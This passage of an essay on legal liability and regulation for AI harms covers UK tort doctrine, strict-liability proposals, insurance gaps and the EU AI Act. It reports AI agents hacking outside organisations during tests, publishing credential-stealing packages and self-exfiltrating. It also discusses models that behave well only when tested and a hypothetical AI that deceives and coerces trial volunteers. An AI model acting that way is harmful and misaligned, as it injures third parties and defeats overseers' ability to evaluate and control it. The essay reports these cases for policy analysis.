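If the Trust pays, it can try to recover the money from the developer. The purchase contract may contain an indemnity. If not, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets the Trust claim a share from anyone else who is liable for the same damage. The Trust would have to show that the developer was also legally responsible to the patient, and the contract might cap or exclude the claim. Taxpayers could end up paying for the developer's mistake, although the patient would still be compensated.

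The weak point in this chain is that it depends on negligence. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that under the leading case, a 2013 Supreme Court decision about a school, the organisation answers for the *negligence* of whoever performs the work. The hospital example assumes the defect was somebody's fault. If the developer was careful too, and the tool failed in a way nobody could have predicted, the patient's claim looks much less secure. The paper adds that non-delegable duties are rare. A customer of a bank or an online shop would usually have no equivalent claim.

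English product liability law can apply even when no one was careless, but the drafters think it covers AI only as part of a physical product. The same error might therefore lead to strict liability if the software came inside a scanner, but not if the hospital used it online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing that rule.

Sometimes several companies contribute to one injury, and each can argue that the harm would have happened without its contribution. For these cases, the final Statement adds the principle of material contribution to damage. In its example, two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, negligently discharge the same amount into a river and together push the pollution above a threshold. The principle matters more if there is a third plant and any two would have been enough, because then no single plant's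 waste was necessary to cause the damage. A court can still hold each of them liable. Judges have used the principle mostly in cases of industrial disease and clinical negligence. It could suit an AI supply chain in which poor data, weak testing and careless use all played a part, but it applies only to parties that were at fault.

### Criminals, and agents that act on their own

The rules discussed so far concern a tool that gives a wrong answer. With frontier models, a criminal could also use the model to do harm, or an AI agent could do harm without anyone asking it to.

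English law does not usually make one person responsible for a stranger's crime, but it makes an exception for someone who created a "source of danger" that the stranger exploits. The drafters consider it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable on this basis if it released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm the model could do. They expect such cases to be rare, and they think the facts would have to be more extreme for a more general-purpose system. They compare the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers will stab people but is not generally liable when they do.

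A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because a misused AI model could do far more damage than a knife. It points to a 2021 case in which the Court of Appeal let a claim proceed against a shipbroker that had sold an old ship knowing it would probably go to a dangerous breaking yard in Bangladesh. Another difference is that a knife manufacturer has no control over the knife after the sale, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, refuse them and close accounts. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the drafters accept that a company may be liable for misuse that it could and should have prevented. That fits the provider of a hosted chatbot much better than a knife manufacturer. A developer that lets anyone download its model is closer to the knife manufacturer, because it has less control afterwards.

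The drafters are firmer about agents that act on their own, and think it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm they cause, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Mandagere explains that the drafters compare such a system to a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not relieve a careless adult of responsibility.

This is the most useful part of the Statement for AI safety, because each published incident or evaluation makes it harder for a careless developer to claim that it couldn't have foreseen a harm, without any legislature having to amend the law. Before July 2026, a company testing hacking agents might have argued that nobody could expect them to attack an outside business to learn how the test was scored, but that argument would be hard to make now.

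The personal injury lawyers had worried that a court might treat behaviour a system learned for itself as a new event that breaks the link between the developer's choices and the injury, leaving what they called a "justice gap". The drafters' answer is reassuring about familiar kinds of failure, but the gap remains for new kinds. A&O Shearman reports that the drafters also admit that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops.

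### How much the Statement can settle

The Statement does not bind any court, and the taskforce wrote that it was not legal advice. It may still carry weight, since *AI liability clarified* (Legal IT Insider, 2026) notes that English judges adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The cryptoasset example supports letting judges rule before Parliament legislates, but Parliament did pass a law in 2025 that recognised digital assets as a new category of property.

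Very few cases about liability for AI have reached the English courts, so the Statement is largely a prediction about how judges will extend older decisions. In his lecture, Vos contrasts it with the uncertainty elsewhere. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in February 2025, and lawyers now have to work out how the EU's new product liability rules apply to online services. In the United States, courts disagree about whether the constitutional protection of free speech shields AI companies from claims. But American law looks unsettled partly because people have sued and judges have disagreed, and English law may look clearer only because hardly anyone has tested it in court.

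The taskforce also has an interest in the answer. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* describes its job as promoting the use of English law for digital innovation, and Whittaker belonged to the expert group that advised the drafters. That doesn't make the legal reasoning wrong, but it is a reason to give weight to the doubts of bodies with a different job. Lawyers at the Law Commission wrote in its *AI and the Law* (2025) that it was "not yet clear" whether legal systems that developed to guide human behaviour would work equally well for AI.

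The drafters considered only unintended harm under private law, and they left out data protection and the use of AI by public authorities, among other subjects. Even if they are right on every point, they have shown only that English law can usually identify who should pay after an accident. They did not consider whether anyone can make a developer fix a dangerous system before an accident happens.

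The Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked for more clarity while the Statement was still a draft. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, welcomed the project in March 2026 but told the Law Gazette that claimants needed an easier way to prove what caused a harm and who must pay. He also wanted guidance on how professional standards change when practitioners use AI. The final version says more about both causation and professional duties, and *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) reports that the society welcomed it as "much needed clarity". However, clearer law does not necessarily make a claim easier to prove, because only judges or Parliament, not the Statement's drafters, can change the burden of proof.

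The personal injury lawyers made the same point about money. If nobody knows how a court will treat causation, a law firm that takes an AI case takes a large risk, and an injured person may not find a firm willing to do it. The lawyers gave the example of a fridge that catches fire after a software update. The drafters had said that the owner need only show that the fridge was defective, regardless of what went wrong inside it. The lawyers replied that the manufacturer might blame a chip maker in another country, and that the owner would have the burnt fridge but no access to its software. Even if a court is willing to be lenient about missing evidence, that helps only people who can afford to bring a case.

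### General-purpose models: a working rule or a gap?

The drafters conclude that the developer of a general-purpose model is, in most circumstances, unlikely to be liable for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Because these developers make the most capable systems, this could mean that the law is working sensibly or that it fails to cover the main source of risk.

There is a good case that the foreseeability rule is working. Nobody can take precautions against a use they could not have imagined. If a small company turns a general chatbot into a scan reader and tests it on forty patients, most of the blame belongs to that company, which chose the use and could have tested it properly. The rule still leaves model developers open to some claims. Mandagere notes that they may owe a duty where harm foreseeably follows from a foreseeable use, and compares the pending Californian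 case of Raine v OpenAI, in which the claimants allege that ChatGPT encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts and told him about methods. OpenAI says that ChatGPT urged him more than a hundred times to contact crisis services. Whoever is right, a developer can foresee that distressed people will confide in a chatbot.

The difficulty is deciding how broadly to describe a use. The drafters observe that it may be hard to show that any particular use of a general-purpose model was foreseeable, because the model has so many. Taken literally, this would make a claim about any one use weaker the more uses a company sells its model for. A court could avoid that result by asking whether the developer should have foreseen medical use in general, rather than use by a particular hospital. No English court has yet had to choose between the broad and narrow descriptions.

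Some failures also begin in the model itself, where the companies that build on it cannot find them. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass every reasonable check by an application developer and then fail with a real patient. The application developer would have been careful, and the model's developer may have been too, by the standards of a field that cannot yet rule such behaviour out. If nobody owed the patient a non-delegable duty, nobody has to pay compensation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the drafters' description of the position where nobody is at fault and strict liability does not apply: "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

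This gap in compensation does not come from a failure to understand AI, since the drafters listed unpredictability and opacity at the start and still applied a rule based on fault. Negligence law has always left some people uncompensated, like the neighbour whose boiler valve would have stuck even after a perfect pressure test. Such accidents are rare enough with boilers that the rule seems tolerable. If unpredictable behaviour is a normal property of AI models, accidents without provable fault may be much more common, leaving far more people to bear their own losses.

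## The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, the developer would bear the losses that nobody carelessly caused, instead of the injured person. A court would still have to find that the model caused the harm, but it would not have to decide which tests a careful developer runs or whether a sandbox was good enough. That makes strict liability attractive if judges and legislators understand AI safety poorly.

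Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has made this argument in several papers. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says that governments cannot yet specify a procedure that makes an AI system safe, and that the leading companies don't know how to build safe systems either. The companies have most of the expertise, so Weil wants the law to give them a strong reason to learn how. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused might wait six months for better ways of examining its model, even if no regulator ordered the delay.

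Weil also thinks that negligence law has little influence on whether developers go ahead with a system at all, because courts focus on precautions. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees. A drug company can be negligent just for selling a medicine that is too harmful for anyone to take, and a court could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way.

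### Dynamite, wild animals and frontier models

American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the neighbour's cracked walls, no matter how carefully it set the charge. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil argues that the law should treat frontier AI development like blasting or keeping wild animals.

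Courts draw on two versions of the test, both from the American Law Institute's Restatements, which summarise the common law. The Second Restatement lists six factors to weigh: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place where it happens, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger. The Third Restatement requires only that the activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it is not in common usage.

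Frontier training is uncommon for now because few companies can afford the computing power. Using a chatbot is common, but that is a different activity. Ramakrishnan expects the argument to weaken as more developers become able to build models with dangerous capabilities.

The risk that remains after reasonable care is harder to assess. Long experience shows how often blasting goes wrong even when done carefully, but there is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI. A judge would therefore have to form a view on AI safety before applying strict liability, although the rule was supposed to make that unnecessary.

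Another obstacle is that courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. A blasting company is strictly liable, but the shop that sold it the dynamite usually isn't. The American Law Institute similarly attributes the danger of guns to their improper use, not their sale. A developer that sells access to a model resembles the shop, while one that runs its own hacking agents, as OpenAI did in July 2026, is closer to the blasting company. The existing doctrine therefore fits accidents during testing and internal deployment better than it fits misuse of a released model, and a court would probably hesitate to apply it to frontier development as a whole.

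### A bill for catastrophes

A legislature can avoid these difficulties by declaring that the activity is abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, has drafted a bill for American states that would do so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), which it published on 24 July, covers the development, training and release of frontier models. It would make a developer strictly liable if its model caused any of these:

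- 100 or more deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

Deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over 12 months, so no single disaster has to reach the threshold.

The bill applies to companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and control a model capable of catastrophic harm. It also covers parent companies that manage the work day to day, but not passive investors. If one frontier developer builds on another's model, a victim can recover the full amount from either, and the one that pays can claim a share from the other.

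The bill would exempt everyone else in the supply chain from the new liability, including hospitals that use the model, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users, although existing law would still apply to them. This would help companies that now face pressure from both their customers and the model's developer. The bill would void any contract term that makes a customer cover a frontier developer's liability under the Act. The developer also could not use its terms of service to cap what it owes a victim or force the claim into arbitration.

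Under the bill, a developer could not escape liability by proving that it took every reasonable precaution, or that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The developer could still argue that its model did not cause the harm, that the harm fell below the threshold, or that the victim sued more than six years after discovering the injury.

The threshold produces some odd results. If a model caused 99 deaths, the families would have to rely on existing law, but one more death would give all of them a strict liability claim. To bring that claim, a single family might have to prove what caused 99 other deaths as well as its own relative's. Because the rule counts deaths cumulatively, the bill could also cover far more than sudden disasters. If a court found that a popular chatbot had caused 100 suicides in a year, its developer would face the same rule as one whose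 model had helped to make a biological weapon.

The break-in at Hugging Face almost certainly falls below every threshold, so the bill would not have helped the company. The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would classify frontier models as products and could apply to smaller harms. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers pay for injuries to people who were not using the system, if the same conduct by a human would have been negligent or intentional wrongdoing. Hugging Face might have had a claim under such a rule, because a person who broke into its systems would plainly have done something wrong.

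### Misuse, lost benefits and open models

The institute's summary of its bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives the example of a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. The attacker would be the main wrongdoer, but the developer would pay. Ramakrishnan's example makes this look less reasonable. A model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties a stranger's crypto wallet. Few people would want the developer to pay for the theft just because the model taught well.

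The institute's bill would not cover that theft because it is too small. But if the same student used the same lessons to shut down a power grid, the developer could be strictly liable. The bill contains no exception for misuse, and it leaves courts to decide whether the criminal's choice breaks the causal link between the model and the harm. Its supporters can argue that the attacker will rarely be able to compensate anyone, whereas the developer can at least add safeguards.

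A narrower rule could apply only to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities. Designing a new pathogen would clearly qualify and sending emails efficiently would not, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw a clear line between these extremes. A model that can attack infrastructure on its own is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in complicated software, which is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in simple software. Deciding which of them is abnormally dangerous involves much the same judgement as a negligence case.

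Ramakrishnan objects more broadly that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Many users may avoid a dangerous mistake, but the developer earns very little from that. If one user uses an answer to harm themselves and the developer has to pay regardless of fault, its cheapest response is to make the model refuse all such questions.

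In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes grants, tax credits and prizes for useful kinds of AI development to address this. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not change the developer's calculation about any particular answer, and that legislators are unlikely to create subsidies precise enough to do so. A much older response comes from an English court, which held in 1880 that if a dangerous machine could not earn enough to pay for the damage it did, its use ought to be suppressed. Vaccines are a good counterexample, because liability has probably driven some very valuable ones off the market.

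This objection is persuasive against strict liability for everyday harm. It is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, since refusing to discuss medication doses does little to prevent a pandemic. However, the bill's cumulative rule blurs the distinction between everyday and catastrophic harm. The objection matters more for abilities such as finding software flaws, which are useful to both attackers and defenders.

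Kevin Frazier worries in his AI Frontiers article that small companies, without the compliance teams large developers have, may struggle to follow different liability rules in every state. The institute's computing threshold exempts small companies, but they could still suffer if large developers raised prices or withheld models to limit their risk.

Open-weight developers, which publish a model's weights for anyone to download, face a greater risk because they have little control over the copies. For five years after release, the bill would make them strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any copy or any model derived from it. That wording raises the question of what the developer should have expected, which strict liability usually avoids. The clause also uses the term "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines. Ramakrishnan argues that open release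 can be worthwhile despite the danger, because it lets outsiders study a model's safety and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. Strict liability applies whether or not those benefits justify a release.

Victims would also have to prove causation, as they do now. If attackers black out a city, the victims must show which model the attackers used. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep records of requests, but it may have no records of how a downloaded copy was used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a reason to prefer releasing a downloadable model, which is more dangerous. Developers have the same incentive under negligence, but there they must also consider that a jury may find the release itself careless.

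### Harm too large to pay for

A company held strictly liable cannot pay more than it has. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, according to an article in Lawfare, and COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, according to an estimate quoted on Oxford Law Blogs (2025). Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay the full damages "judgment-proof", and every AI company would be judgment-proof in a large enough catastrophe.

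A developer's limited assets can weaken its incentive to prevent harm, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm, meaning the amount multiplied by its probability, is $1 billion. But if the developer is worth $100 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is only $10 million. Spending $50 million to remove the risk would be well worth it for society, but a purely self-interested company would not do it.

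Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability can give worse incentives than negligence to a company that could not pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. One disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion, but the release that risks the larger disaster would be more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to give up the higher profit. Under negligence, it has some reason to choose the safer release, because if a disaster followed, a jury might decide that the company took reasonable care and owes nothing. The institute's bill is open to this criticism because it does not require developers to carry insurance or show that they could pay.

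Weil proposes collecting the missing money in cases where an accident did limited harm but could have been much worse. Courts can sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually for outrageous conduct. Weil would use them to charge a developer for the catastrophe it risked. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. They can sue for their injuries, and the company can pay. But the incident also shows that the system will deceive and coerce people to complete a task, and that behavior might have done far more damage in another setting.

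In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that one claimant should receive:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm for which victims could not in practice collect compensation. The jury would base it on what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or deployed the system. CP is this claimant's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total expected harm of the kind the company could pay for. EP measures how much precautions against this claimant's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the claimant's expected harm also halves the catastrophic risk, EP is 1, and if it reduces that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all the harms the company could pay for.

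In the invented example, the company could not pay $9.9 trillion of the $10 trillion, so N is $990 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident, in which the model shuts down a hospital group's computers and does $200 million of damage. CT is then $20 million, CP is $200 million and the last fraction is 1. The formula gives punitive damages of $9.9 billion, which the company can afford. Since the accident has a 1 in 10 chance, this adds $990 million to the company's expected costs. Together with the $10 million it already faced from the catastrophe, that makes the full $1 billion.

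The calculation works only if the smaller accident is much more likely than the catastrophe. If the chance of the smaller accident were 1 in 1,000, the award would have to be $990 billion, and the company would again be judgment-proof. With these figures, the chance has to be about 1 in 100 or higher for the company to be able to pay. If no smaller accident came before the catastrophe, courts would have no earlier case in which to award the damages.

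Punitive damages also depend on whether CT means expected or actual harm. Weil defines it as expected harm but later describes estimating it by how much harm "the system has actually done". If CT means actual harm, the hospital group would receive $990 million in punitive damages, but the company's expected cost from them would be only $99 million, so most of the gap would remain.

A company might respond by preventing small, embarrassing accidents while leaving the larger danger untouched. Weil acknowledges this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and therefore wants the punitive damages formula to give heavy weight to the link between the two risks. The largest awards would then be for the accidents whose prevention does most to prevent a catastrophe. But a company that eliminated every accident it could pay damages for would still owe no punitive damages, whatever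 risk remained.

Estimating N would be the hardest part of a trial. Weil suggests using evaluations to list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then estimating for each one whether the model can do it and how likely it is to try. These estimates could be badly wrong if the model recognised the tests. If one expert put the risk at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, an award based on the second estimate would be a hundred times smaller. Weil replies that juries already put a price on pain and suffering, and that random errors matter little as long as juries are not biased in one direction. That is a reasonable answer to random error, but nobody can check for bias in estimates of something that has never happened. The jury would also need to know more about AI safety than it would in most negligence cases, so this version of the proposal loses much of the original appeal of strict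 liability.

Current American law is another barrier, because punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness and the Constitution limits their size relative to compensation. The award in the example is about 50 times the hospital group's loss. In the version of the 2024 article on LawAI's website, Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to allow high multiples but notes that some precedents support them. Weil also argues that requiring malice makes little sense if the damages are meant to deter risks that compensation alone does not deter.

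### What insurers cover

Insurance would let victims collect more, and an insurer might charge more for a riskier model. Weil would apply ordinary compensation to harm below the largest policy a developer can buy, and the punitive formula to harm above it. In the AXRP interview, Weil thought that the largest insurance policies of any kind covered about $10 billion.

The cover that AI developers are known to have is much smaller. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source said the figure was significantly lower. In October 2026, Munich Re offered a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said the largest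 developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reported that Anthropic had warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Insurers are more worried about many claims at once than about one large claim. According to *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company. They cannot easily price the risk that a fault in one widely used model will lead to thousands of claims from the businesses that rely on it.

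Businesses that use AI have often had cover for its harms without knowing it, because older policies do not mention AI. Brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Insurers have since begun to remove this cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for most American commercial insurers, published clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counted 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for such policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

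These filings do not show how many customers have lost cover. AIG, for example, asked permission to use an exclusion but said it had no immediate plans to do so. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that even the Verisk executive who helped write the standard clauses did not know how many insurers were adopting them. New policies written for AI can also have gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

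More insurance would not necessarily benefit everyone strict liability is meant to protect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many injured people already have health insurance. If a developer's insurer also pays for their injuries, the public pays for overlapping cover, partly through higher prices for AI products. People could be worse off if the extra safety were worth less than the extra premiums. The argument is strongest against strict liability for all commercial AI, and it matters less in a catastrophe that also overwhelms the victims' own insurers.

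The nuclear industry offers another way to deal with harm that no company can afford. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that frontier developers alone should be strictly liable for the most serious AI incidents, up to a limit, and legally required to insure against that liability. The scheme would include events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses, the kind of near miss that also concerns Weil. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation, because they would have to pay for failures.

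A requirement to buy insurance works only if someone will sell it, and a limit on liability leaves the largest losses with the victims or the state. Some industry officials have asked the US government to provide a backstop. A backstop would help victims, but unless developers paid a price for it that reflected their own risks, they would again have little financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

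## The case for regulation before harm occurs

Even a developer that could afford to compensate for a catastrophe could not reverse it, so supporters of advance regulation want officials to address the danger before anyone is harmed.

Van der Merwe and colleagues see a useful role for tort law but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. A claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, while frontier models change within months. A court ruling in 2032 that a 2026 test was careless would be judging a kind of model that nobody builds any more. Some harms also have no obvious claimant. A person whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system helped the thief, and election interference may not injure anyone in a way that tort law recognises.

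The case for acting early is strongest when models are dangerous enough to worry about but cannot yet cause the most severe harm. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, current models are at that stage. They can hack into technology companies but do not yet have the ability or propensity to shut down a whole region's power grid. To act in time, officials need to know roughly what models can do, and AI companies hold most of that knowledge.

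Lawsuits can reveal some evidence of danger. Ramakrishnan notes that claimants' lawyers have uncovered evidence that cars were dangerous, which helped start recalls. But lawyers usually begin looking after an injury, and they look for whatever will win the case. A regulator can ask every developer the same question before anything has gone wrong.

### Whether liability discourages companies from looking

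Ramakrishnan also claims that fear of liability can reduce what anyone knows about the risks of AI. Suppose a safety team wants to test whether a model deceives its users. If the team finds evidence of deception, a claimant could later use the results in court to help prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which might justify punitive damages. If the company never ran the tests, it would have no such results to disclose.

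Makers of chemicals and cars face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test their products and disclose hazards. Ramakrishnan considers the problem worse in AI because American developers face no similar regulator and society depends heavily on the developers themselves to discover the risks.

One reply is that a company can be negligent for not knowing about a risk it should have known about. A company that investigates can also offer its work as evidence of care. Both sides argue this way in Raine v OpenAI. The claimants allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed.

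Whether this reply succeeds depends on how reliably courts penalize developers for not testing. Suppose a flaw has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 billion of harm and would cost $8 million to fix. The expected harm is $10 million, so the fix is worth making. A developer that finds the flaw will probably fix it, because releasing the model anyway would risk punitive damages on top of compensation. If the developer doesn't look, and juries would call that careless in only four cases out of ten, its expected liability is $4 million. That is $4 million less than the fix, and the developer also saves the price of the test. If juries would call it careless nine times out of ten, the expected liability would be $9 million, and a test costing less than $1 million would be worth running.

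For well-known dangers, juries may come close to the higher figure. A company that released a chatbot today without checking how it responds to suicidal users would struggle to explain why. For a danger nobody has described yet, the lower figure is more realistic, because the claimant would have to identify the test a reasonable company would have run and show that running it would have made a difference. Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore most convincing for new dangers, the ones society most needs developers to look for.

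Developers still investigate their models and publish what they find. Anthropic and Google have both disclosed that their models hacked outside organisations during tests, and Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of its models in September 2026. These examples show that the discouragement is not overwhelming, but not that it is small, because nobody can count the investigations that companies decided against.

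Legislatures could make it more expensive for developers to remain ignorant of their systems' dangers. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against a developer that failed to discover or disclose the harm it caused, or that never hired independent investigators. Directors might also be personally liable after a catastrophe. In the invented example, penalties like these could easily make testing the cheaper choice. But they would apply only after a successful lawsuit, so a hidden danger that had not yet hurt anyone would still cost the company nothing.

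Liability can also make a company more reckless after a disaster. If the company expects to go bankrupt when the case ends, it has little left to lose by rushing out a more powerful model, which might earn enough to save it. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection".

In 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that direct regulation of AI might be premature, and that tort law was the best way to regulate it. The 2026 article concludes instead that, because highly dangerous capabilities have begun to appear, the law must require developers to investigate and reduce the risks, and must give independent people the power to check that they do.

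### How the EU AI Act defines the danger

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the fullest attempt so far to write such duties into law. Its drafters originally focused on AI systems with a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications. They added a chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The strictest rules in that chapter apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models.

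The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the models. Because foreseeable harm is enough, a model can pose a systemic risk before it has harmed anyone.

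High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this test is relative, the definition, read literally, could stop applying to a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen once a more capable model comes out, even though the older model is no safer than before.

A computing threshold makes the rule easier to apply. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

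Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, describes the dangers more concretely, including weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure and models that copy themselves. It also refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is close to how safety researchers describe their subject. The Act's articles never mention alignment. A recital can help a court interpret the articles of an EU law, but it does not create duties of its own.

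### What developers have to do

Article 55 gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four additional duties:

- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that come from developing the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
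- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The first two duties address Ramakrishnan's worry. A company that avoids finding out what its model can do breaks the law, even if the model never hurts anyone. The Act gives little detail about how much testing is enough. Most of that detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign and use to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. A company that refuses still has the duties in Article 55, but it has to show in some other way that it meets them.

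The Code's chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes loss of control much as safety researchers do. The possible sources it lists include misalignment, deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

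A signatory must define in advance what level of each risk it would accept, then test the model and continue only if it judges the risk acceptable. The company therefore sets its own limit, but must explain its choice to the AI Office. This is sensible while the science is young, but it leaves much of the judgement to the company, which has the most to gain from a release.

### An incident rule borrowed from another part of the Act

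The reporting duty is less well designed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. The EU's drafters wrote their definition of a serious incident for AI systems with particular purposes and never adapted it for general-purpose models. The definition covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

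LawAI applied this list to the July break-in at Hugging Face. Only harm to property seemed a plausible fit, and lawyers generally understand "property" here to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report. The Act requires companies to reduce foreseeable risks before anyone is hurt, but its definition of an incident, much like SB 53's, mostly requires that harm has already occurred.

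The Commission has tried to fix this by interpretation. Under its guidelines, serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as cyberattacks and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code says much the same, and gives signatories five days to send a first report of such a breach. LawAI points out that the word "self" implies that the model can be the attacker as well as the target, which would cover the July incident.

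This is a reasonable reading of a law meant to give regulators early warning, but neither document binds a court. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not about one in May 2026, when its agents flooded a public library of software written in the Ruby language with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason.

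LawAI wants the Commission to confirm that attacks by a model count as reportable incidents, and to clarify whether near misses do. It also proposes a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. In aviation, people who report certain mistakes receive protection from penalties. A similar rule for AI could make developers less afraid to report incidents, but it would need limits so that a developer could not excuse a reckless test by reporting it promptly.

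### Does the Act cover an agent that escapes during a test?

A definition of an incident only helps if the Act applies to the model. The Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A separate exemption for AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research would be harder for a commercial developer to rely on.

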